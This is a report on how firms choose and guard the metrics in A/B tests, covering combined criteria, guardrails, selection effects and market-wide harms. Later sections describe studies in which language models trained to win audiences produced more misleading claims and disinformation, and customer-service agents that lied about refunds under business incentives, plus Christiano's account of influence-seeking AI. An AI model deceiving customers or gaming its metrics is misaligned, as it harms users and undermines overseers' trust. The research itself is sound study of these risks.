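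### Metric error remains

All these methods, including a retest, estimate the true metric value, so they do not correct metric error. A shop that corrects its estimate of a misleading headline's click gain from 12% to 8% has a better forecast of clicks, but it still does not know how the headline affects profit.

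## Combined criteria and guardrail metrics

Firms can reduce metric error by using more than one metric. Many use both an overall evaluation criterion, which combines several metrics into a single score for launch decisions, and guardrails, which limit how much a change may worsen metrics it isn't meant to improve.

### What a search engine should count

In a 2012 paper, Kohavi and colleagues describe a test at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant compared with the bad results. Bing's two main long-term goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so a team that judged changes by these numbers would have had a reason to make the results worse.

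To find a better criterion, the researchers split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions per user) × (queries per session).

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, so that number cannot show whether a change is good. Queries per session should fall when people find answers faster, although they also fall when people give up. Sessions per user should rise, because satisfied people come back. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion.

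Kohavi and colleagues advise firms to choose short-term metrics with a customer's lifetime value in mind. They warn against any criterion a firm can easily improve by doing something clearly bad for its business.

### Setting the weights

Most combined criteria are weighted sums. Managers can set the weights by judgment, as in an example from *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026), where one unit of profit is worth ten units of revenue. A firm can also estimate them from past experiments, as Chou does for Netflix.

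The earlier headline example shows how much the weights matter. Each point of exaggeration adds two points to the click metric but subtracts one point from the intended value. Suppose it also adds one point to a measure of complaints, and the shop scores headlines by clicks minus w times complaints. The table shows the average intended value of the highest-scoring headline among 1,000.

| Weight on complaints (w) | Winner's intended value |
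|---|---|
| 0 | −1.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 3.9 |

The correct weight is 3. The shop does only slightly worse with a weight of 6, but with a weight of 1 the headline it picks is no better than a random one. A firm that is unsure how harmful something is may therefore do better to overestimate the harm.

The best weights also depend on how strict the launch rule is. Chou shows that a stricter significance threshold favors less noisy metrics, even if they agree less well with the firm's goal. With Chou's simulation settings and 20,000 users per group, the best weight on the proxy metric rises from about 11% to 22% when the threshold for gains is tightened from 5% to 0.5%. A firm that tightens its threshold because it tests many candidates may thus accept more metric error in exchange for less noise.

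The firm should fix the weights before it sees any results. Suppose a change has no effect on any of five independent metrics. With fixed weights, the combined gain is significant 2.5% of the time, but a team that can choose any positive weights after seeing the results can make it significant 23% of the time.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) lists practical drawbacks of combined criteria. Designing one takes long research and broad agreement within the firm, and a large firm's businesses may be too different for a single criterion. Staff may also struggle to understand a result that mixes many outcomes. The researchers work at the music service Spotify, which instead uses a launch rule with separate metrics.

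### Limits on harm

Bing (2013) describes a test meant to raise revenue per user without worsening key measures of user engagement. Adding extra links to ads raised revenue, but engagement fell, probably because the ads took up more space. Bing then kept the links but showed fewer ads per search. This version still brought in tens of millions of dollars more per year, with no net effect on users. The limit on engagement losses led Bing to a better version. A weighted sum of revenue and engagement might not have done so if the first version's revenue gain had outweighed the harm.

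InfoQ's *Airbnb* (2021) describes three guardrails meant to stop teams at the home-rental company Airbnb from improving their own metrics in ways that hurt other teams.

1. If a metric falls by more than a threshold t, the change goes to the affected teams for review.
2. The test must run until the standard error is below a set fraction of t, such as 0.8.
3. For especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, any statistically significant loss leads to a review, however small it is.

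The second guardrail limits the errors of the first. With a standard error of 0.8t, a harmless change has an 11% chance of showing a loss above t, and a change that lowers the metric by 2t has an 11% chance of passing. A change with a true loss of exactly t has a 50% chance of passing. A firm that wants fewer errors needs larger tests or a higher threshold.

At Airbnb, crossing a limit leads to a discussion, so a large gain can still win the argument. A strict guardrail rules this out.

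### A penalty at Kuaishou and a veto at NetEase

Two of the AI systems described earlier handle this differently. Kuaishou's A/B Agent rates each completed experiment by the formula

U = Σ wⱼ · dⱼ − λ · Σ wₖ · max(0, −dₖ).

The first sum covers the metrics that the agent tries to improve, and the second covers the guardrails. Each d is a measured change, which the agent scales down if the evidence is weak. The weights w express importance, and λ determines how much a guardrail loss counts.

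NetEase's AutoLR also gives each candidate a score, but first checks every protected metric k on its own. A candidate can pass only if

qₖ · (mₖ(new) − mₖ(old)) ≥ −εₖ for every k.

Here m is the metric's value, q is +1 if the metric should rise and −1 if it should fall, and ε is the largest loss the engineers allow. The system discards any candidate that breaks one of these limits, whatever its score.

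Suppose candidate A raises sales by 5% but lowers watch time by 1%, while candidate B raises sales by 2% and doesn't change watch time. With weights of one and λ = 2, Kuaishou's formula gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2, so A ranks higher. Under NetEase's rule, with a limit of 0.5% on the drop in watch time, only B can pass. Raising λ above 3 in Kuaishou's formula would put B ahead of A, but a 10% sales gain could still make up for the same loss of watch time.

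In Kuaishou's live trial, for example, the second strategy raised sales by 2.57%, but all four guardrail metrics fell, by 1.37% in total. Jiang and colleagues do not publish their weights, but if all weights were one and the agent did not scale any results down, the strategy would still have a positive rating for any λ below about 1.9.

A veto has the opposite weakness, because it has no effect on losses within the limit. Ten launches that each lower watch time by 0.4% would all pass a limit of 0.5%, but together they would lower it by about 4%. Kuaishou's penalty applies to each of these losses.

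Noise affects both designs. Since the penalty counts losses but not gains, the penalty for a harmless candidate averages 0.4 standard errors per guardrail, before any scaling or weighting. The formula therefore favors candidates with precisely measured guardrails. AutoLR applies its limits to single offline runs, so chance can block a harmless change or let a harmful one through.

The two systems also differ less than their formulas suggest. Kuaishou's agent treats guardrails as hard limits when it selects strategies for testing, but at that stage it has only AI judges' assessments to rely on. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* suggests a third design, which gives the protected metric a very large weight in an ordinary weighted sum. This penalizes losses in that metric heavily, but it also rewards gains, so a lucky guardrail result could lead a firm to choose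 an otherwise bad change.

### Missing evidence of harm

Jiang and colleagues report that Kuaishou's winning strategy had positive effects on all four guardrail metrics, but every interval includes zero. Sales through live streams, for example, rose by 0.81%, with an interval from −0.43% to +2.05%. The data are compatible with small losses, and whether that is acceptable depends on how large a loss Kuaishou would tolerate.

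Schultzberg and colleagues distinguish two tests for guardrail metrics. A deterioration test blocks a launch only if the metric is significantly worse. A non-inferiority test allows a launch only if the data rule out a loss larger than a margin the firm set in advance.

Suppose the margin is 1% and both tests use a 5% significance level. The table shows how often a change passes in a small test, with a standard error of one percentage point, and in a large test with about six times as many users.

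| True effect on the guardrail | Deterioration, small | Deterioration, large | Non-inferiority, small | Non-inferiority, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% | 26% | 80% |
| −1% | 74% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| −1.5% | 56% | 2% | 2% | under 1% |

With a deterioration test, a smaller sample makes it easier to launch a harmful change. A firm that splits the same traffic among more AI-generated candidates would therefore let more harmful changes through, even if it kept the same rule. With a non-inferiority test, a smaller sample mostly blocks harmless changes. The firm loses good candidates, but it will notice that few candidates pass.

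### Error rates for the whole rule

A firm with several metrics needs to control the error rates of its launch decision, not just those of each test. Spotify's basic rule is to launch a change if at least one success metric improves significantly and every guardrail passes a non-inferiority test.

Because each success metric can justify a launch on its own, the firm has to divide its significance level among them. Guardrails don't count in this division, because adding one can only make a launch less likely. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a test with two success metrics and ten guardrails. The firm should test each success metric at a level of 2.5%, but many would count all twelve metrics and use 0.4%, which makes real gains much harder to detect.

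Wrongly passing a guardrail should count as a launch error even if the change really improves a success metric, though Schultzberg argues otherwise. Guardrails exist to stop changes that bring a real gain and an unacceptable harm. The rule does limit this error, because a change that worsens a guardrail metric by the full margin or more has at most a 5% chance of passing that guardrail, and therefore of launching.

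The main drawback of using many guardrails is that they block good changes. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8^10). To keep an 80% chance of launching a good change, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the allowed 20% risk of missing it by the number of guardrails plus one. With ten guardrails, each test then needs a power of about 98%, which requires about 2.3 times as many users as a power of 80%.

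Spotify's full rule also requires that no metric be significantly worse and that the experiment pass quality checks, such as whether the groups have the expected sizes. The first requirement blocks a change when a large experiment detects a loss smaller than the margin, which the non-inferiority test would allow. These extra tests share a single allowance for false alarms. The researchers' simulations had 14 such tests and a total allowance of 5%, so each test used a significance level of about 0.4%.

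### How broad selection weakens a guardrail

Suppose a firm has 1,000 candidates, of which 100 do harm that the main metric doesn't show. A guardrail stops 80% of the harmful candidates and, by mistake, 5% of the others. This leaves 20 harmful and 855 harmless candidates, so 2.3% of the remaining candidates are harmful.

But the firm launches the survivor with the highest score, not a random one, and harm may raise a candidate's score, as with Bing's crowded ads. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one in each group, and harmless candidates average zero while harmful ones average one. A harmful candidate is then 17 times as likely as a harmless one to score above three, and harmful candidates make up 28% of the survivors scoring that high.

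The top scorer among the survivors is harmful about 29% of the time, compared with 7% if there were only ten candidates, one of them harmful. The guardrail stops the same share of harmful candidates in both cases, but the wider search is more likely to pick one that the guardrail missed. To reduce the harmful share of survivors scoring above three to 5%, the guardrail would have to stop about 97% of harmful candidates instead of 80%.

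The optimizer's curse affects the guardrail results as well as the main score, so the harmful survivors look safer than they are. If the guardrail is a deterioration test with these error rates, and all harmful candidates do equal damage, the true loss is about 2.5 standard errors. The 20 that pass do so because noise hides part of their loss, and their measured loss averages only 1.1 standard errors.

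Testing the winner again on new users removes this luck. If the firm launches the winner only when it passes the same guardrail a second time, the chance that a launched winner is harmful falls from 29% to about 8%. The second test helps only if noise hid the harm in the first.

### How often guardrails stop launches

According to InfoQ, Airbnb's guardrails flagged about 25 experiments a month, and the company stopped about five of them after review. These figures are rough, and without the total number of experiments, they don't show what share was flagged or stopped.

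Rydberg (2026) attributes the 42% in the title of *42% of Spotify experiments get rolled back. That's the point* to guardrail metrics that detected regressions. But in the same article, the 42% also includes changes that only failed to improve their target metric, so guardrails may have stopped a smaller share. In *The Real ROI of Experimentation* (Rydberg, 2026), the 42% are experiments in which teams decided not to launch after guardrails detected problems. Both articles appear on the website of Confidence, the testing platform that Spotify sells, and a high figure benefits the platform.

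Figures in Spotify's *Beyond Winning* imply that at most about 52% of experiments find a regression in the two parts of the company that run about 80% of its experiments. About 64% of experiments there give a result clear enough to act on, including about 12% that find an improvement. The remaining 52% of all experiments with clear results find either a regression or no meaningful effect.

Schultzberg applied Spotify's launch conditions to 1,296 recent experiments, and 23.1% of the comparisons qualified. That figure includes rollouts, which have to pass their guardrails but don't have to show a gain. Schultzberg does not report how many changes failed because of a guardrail, and Zhang and colleagues do not report this for NetEase. The surviving NetEase records show only that AutoLR blocked some changes even though their scores were high enough.

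Some guardrail alarms are false, so a high rate of blocked launches does not prove that guardrails prevent much harm. If a firm checks six independent guardrails at the 5% level without adjustment, 26% of harmless changes will trigger at least one. Spotify's shared allowance should keep this rate much lower. A firm could measure the benefit directly by retesting a random sample of blocked changes to see how many are harmful.

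### Harms outside the metrics

Guardrails work best against known harms that show up quickly in the data. Microsoft recommends computing a core set of metrics, including guardrails, for every experiment on a product, so that catching these harms doesn't depend on each team foreseeing them. Spotify also requires certain guardrails in all experiments, such as app stability, and adds others for the part of the app that a change affects. Guardrails that apply to every experiment are especially useful for AI-generated changes, whose side effects nobody may have thought about.

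Harms that appear slowly are harder to catch. Linden (2012) recalls that pop-up ads won A/B tests at Amazon and stayed on the site for months, until the company could show that they were hurting customer satisfaction and long-term revenue. A guardrail on short-term revenue would not have ruled out the ads.

Even a large test can miss rare harms. If an AI feature fails badly for one user in 100,000, there is a 37% chance that a test with 100,000 users will include no such failure. After a launch to 100 million users, about 1,000 people would experience it.

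A product's uses may also change after the test. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI coding agent whose two-week test covers routine debugging. Users then start to rely on the agent to move code between systems. The firm can reweight its data if the mix of tasks changes, but no amount of debugging data will show how well the agent does a task that was not in the test.

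A combined criterion also fails to prevent harm that it doesn't measure. In the headline example, suppose headlines also differ in how much they frighten readers, and fear affects clicks and the intended value exactly as exaggeration does but causes no complaints. With the correct weight of 3 on complaints, the combined score eliminates the harm from exaggeration, but the search still selects for frightening headlines. The best-scoring headline is then worth no more on average than a random one.

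To find such harms, a firm needs information from outside its metrics. Chou and colleagues suggest user reports, screenshots and human review. A firm can also run a new AI model on real requests while users see only the current model's answers, then compare the two sets of answers. This can reveal dangerous answers before any user sees them, but not how people would react to the new model.

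## From one firm's choices to the wider economy

If many firms choose options using measures that leave out the same things, their errors could become a problem for society. The AI researcher Paul Christiano described one version of this worry in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019).

1. Some goals are easy to measure over short periods, such as persuading people to vote for a candidate. Others are hard to measure, such as helping people work out whom to vote for.
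2. Trial and error works for the measurable goals. Machine learning makes it more powerful by "letting us try a huge number of possible strategies".
3. Institutions pursue proxies, which eventually stop tracking what people want. For corporations the proxy is profit, and raising it comes to mean mostly "manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft".
4. People repair the proxies for a while. When the system becomes too complex for them, they leave the repairs to trial and error as well, which again needs an easily measured goal.

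Regressional Goodhart explains why trying more strategies widens the gap between a metric and the value it is meant to track. But that value still rises if it and the metric's error are independent and normally distributed. Regressional Goodhart alone therefore implies that progress will be smaller than the metrics show. Christiano's prediction that things will get worse requires a further cause, such as strategies that raise the metric by doing harm.

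The second part of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence and do well in training because good scores help them gain it. This is a separate danger, and errors in firms' scores provide little evidence for or against it.

### When selecting on a proxy does harm

Choosing options by a decent metric usually helps. The Netflix study of two-week results supports this, though it could not detect harm that the metric missed.

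In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson makes a more general objection. Economists study what people lose when they rely on agents whose interests differ from their own. Hanson argues that these losses plausibly grow in proportion to the gains, and that the research has not found smarter agents to be more of a problem. However, most models in this research assume that the person in charge knows every action the agent could take, whereas firms search among AI-generated options partly to find ones that nobody had thought of.

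In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example where optimizing a proxy can help or harm, depending on the starting point. Suppose people care equally about x and y but can measure only x. Limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. Maximizing x pushes y to zero and gives a total of about 4.25, which is slightly better than the total of 4 if both started at 2, but worse than the total of 6 if both started at 3.

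In this example, the proxy does harm once the easy improvements are gone, because x can then rise only if y falls. Products that teams have tuned for years may be in this position. If y stands for honesty in selling, a law could limit the harm by raising the minimum for y. Maximizing x would then give a total of 6.0 with a minimum of 2, and 6.6 with a minimum of 3, close to the best possible 6.64.

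### Whether rivals make the same errors

Firms that test on different users have unrelated noise in their results, but they may share metric error. Many of them measure clicks, watch time or retention, and buy models that Kim and colleagues found often make the same mistakes.

Shared errors make it harder for customers to escape a firm's bad choice. Suppose each of three shops has a 20% chance of adopting a hidden fee. If they decide independently, all three will have the fee 0.8% of the time. If they all follow the same AI judge, this happens 20% of the time. Each shop is as likely to have the fee as before, but customers who leave one shop to avoid it will now find it at the other two. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) makes the same point about people who apply to several lenders or employers, and adds that the harm can fall repeatedly on the same people.

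*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), however, doubts that a shared algorithm makes it more likely that someone is shut out everywhere. Markets may also make models' choices less alike. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulates a freight market in which language models choose the carriers. The models' choices were extremely similar on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on how the market's prices, capacities and ratings responded. The paper also cites an experiment in which language models kept making similar choices even when differing was to their advantage, whereas people diversified.

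### Who pays for each error

Noise in a product's score doesn't affect users after launch, because they experience only the product. The firm bears most of the loss. In the earlier example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates scores 3.6 but is worth 0.7, so the firm's forecast is far too high. If switching costs as much as a gain of 1.0 would bring in, the firm loses 0.3. Customers may also have to get used to a pointless change. The firm has good reason to fix the problem, because nobody profits from noise except perhaps employees who earn bonuses for launches.

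Errors in a metric can also hurt the firm, as when a misleading headline attracts people who never buy. But some changes raise profit at customers' expense, and even a perfect measure of profit would favor those changes.

Suppose each candidate creates some new value, which the firm and its customers share equally, and also shifts some money from customers to the firm, for example through a hidden fee. Both amounts average zero, vary independently and have a standard deviation of one. If the firm picks the most profitable of 1,000 candidates, it gains 3.6 on average and its customers lose 2.2. With 10 candidates, the customers lose only 1.0.

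The total still rises, by 1.4 with 1,000 candidates, so the wider search makes society richer overall even though customers lose. If the amount of money shifted varied across candidates less than half as much as the new value does, customers would gain on average too.

Some developers acknowledge that their metric leaves out the customer's interest. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a proxy for choosing which chatbot changes to test, based partly on whether users return within six hours. The paper says that this target "is not user welfare", and that the screening could discard a change that helps an underrepresented group, and no reported metric would show this. Its authors therefore use the proxy only to decide which changes to test, not which to launch.

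### Models trained to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a language model to win customers, voters or readers makes it less honest.

1. A model wrote two pitches for a real product from Amazon's electronics section. Its instructions told it to stay truthful.
2. GPT-4o mini played 20 customers with different biographies. Each commented on the pitches and chose one.
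3. Training made the model more likely to write pitches like the one most customers preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.
4. GPT-4o checked pitches for 1,024 new products for claims that misrepresented them.

The election and social media tasks used candidates' biographies and news articles in the same way. The table shows the results for models that also learned from comments. The last two columns show the share of messages that contained misrepresentation in the sales task or disinformation in the other tasks.

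| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading, before | Misleading, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the election messages and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media also increased for both models. Harm increased in nine of the ten comparisons across the five measures.

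The effect sounds larger in the paper's summary, which pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is how far the win rate exceeded 50%, in percentage points. The 14% is the relative increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, and it comes from a different training method. That is roughly three more misleading pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. If the messages are independent, only Qwen's rise in disinformation on social media is clearly too large to be chance.

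The additional misleading pitches can explain at most 0.3 points of Llama's 5.9-point gain in sales. Most of the gain must come from something else, such as better writing, or from exaggeration that the check did not count as misrepresentation.

Simulated customers are also a weak substitute for real ones, as the attempt to reproduce a retailer's A/B tests showed. El and Zou therefore asked people to compare Llama's pitches. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the simulated result. But they only read the pitches and, like the simulated customers, could not return a product or avoid the seller next time.

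When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not. The effect on honesty therefore depends partly on the audience.

Later studies give mixed results. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained a small Qwen model to earn more when haggling over groceries. The model got better deals and became less honest. When they trained the buyer and seller together, prices moved in the seller's favor and the total gain from trade fell below that of the untrained models.

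*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. The researchers checked that a model knew what a customer was owed, such as a refund, then gave it a business reason to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 almost never lied, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in over half of cases. Training small open models to favor the company did not significantly increase lying, and training for honesty reduced it. Commercial pressure does not always make models dishonest, and developers have some control over whether it does.

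### Whether customers and regulators correct the market

A firm that misleads its customers may lose them or pay a fine. In the example of 1,000 candidates, suppose the firm loses part of the money it shifts from customers. The table shows the average results for the most profitable candidate.

| Share of shifted money the firm loses | Firm's gain | Customers' gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | −2.2 |
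| 50% | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.0 |

With a strong enough penalty, the same wide search benefits customers even if the firm does not care about them, as long as it selects by a profit figure that includes the penalty. But a two-week test will record the revenue from a hidden fee and miss the customers who leave a year later. The firm may then launch a fee it later regrets, and its customers will have paid it in the meantime.

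Customers also have to notice the harm. In the customer-service experiments, some models lied without being told to. Simulated customers who started with little trust caught 72% of these lies from the models that lied most, while those who started with high trust caught 32%. A firm with a good reputation could therefore get away with more for a while, though high-trust customers also lost more trust after a bad experience. Real customers may behave differently.

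Competition can help even if every provider is biased. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies users who consult several AI models from companies with different aims. If a user's goals are close to some weighted average of the companies' goals, the user can do about as well as with one perfectly aligned model. For example, if two travel assistants favor different hotel chains, comparing them exposes both biases. If both favor whichever hotel pays the highest commission, no average of their goals matches the traveler's, and the guarantee doesn't apply. The argument for competition is therefore weaker when providers' metrics share the same error.

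The argument also depends on whether companies tailor their models to each user. If they do, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for many users with different preferences in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*. If each company has to offer everyone the same model, the market can settle on models that give users no useful information. In the simulations of *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), competition steadily raised users' welfare, but the simulated users were well informed and chose rationally. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (2026) adds that a new platform helps only to the extent that it offers something the others lack, and that platforms' strategic reports about their own offers can distort the user's choice.

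Regulators can act where customers cannot see the harm. US law already prohibits deceptive sales practices, and some of the trained models' claims might break it. One model said a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Companies that supply models can set limits too. OpenAI's training service blocked El and Zou from training one of the company's models on the election task, but they found no comparable limits on training for sales or social media engagement.

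### Whether firms can keep repairing their metrics

Firms often change how they judge products when a metric turns out to be harmful, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update and Google did with its search ads. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) found that heavy shallow browsing was often a misleading sign of whether users would stay. Saving items and exploring a topic in depth predicted retention better, and the paper recommends rewarding those behaviors instead.

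Such repairs bring the metric closer to what the firm wants. They help customers only if the firm's long-term interest matches theirs, and people may keep using a product that is bad for them.

AI could also help with the repairs. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman, who also writes about AI risk, expects that people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to align further systems and largely undo things like Facebook's manipulation for clicks. He thinks a world that could no longer do this would go on to lose almost all control, so the gradual decline described in the first part of Christiano's post would not last long. Christiano agrees that this period could be brief.

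The disagreement is partly about who checks the repairs. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 revised launch rules in the simulated shopping app described earlier, accepting every revision that detected more helpful features meant accepting rules that also launched many useless ones. This resembles Christiano's fourth step on a small scale, since the repair followed an easily measured goal. An independent check kept those rules out, but only because the researchers could simulate features they knew did nothing. A firm that revises its measure of customer benefit has no known answers to check against, so it has to follow real customers for longer and ask them about harms its data do not show.
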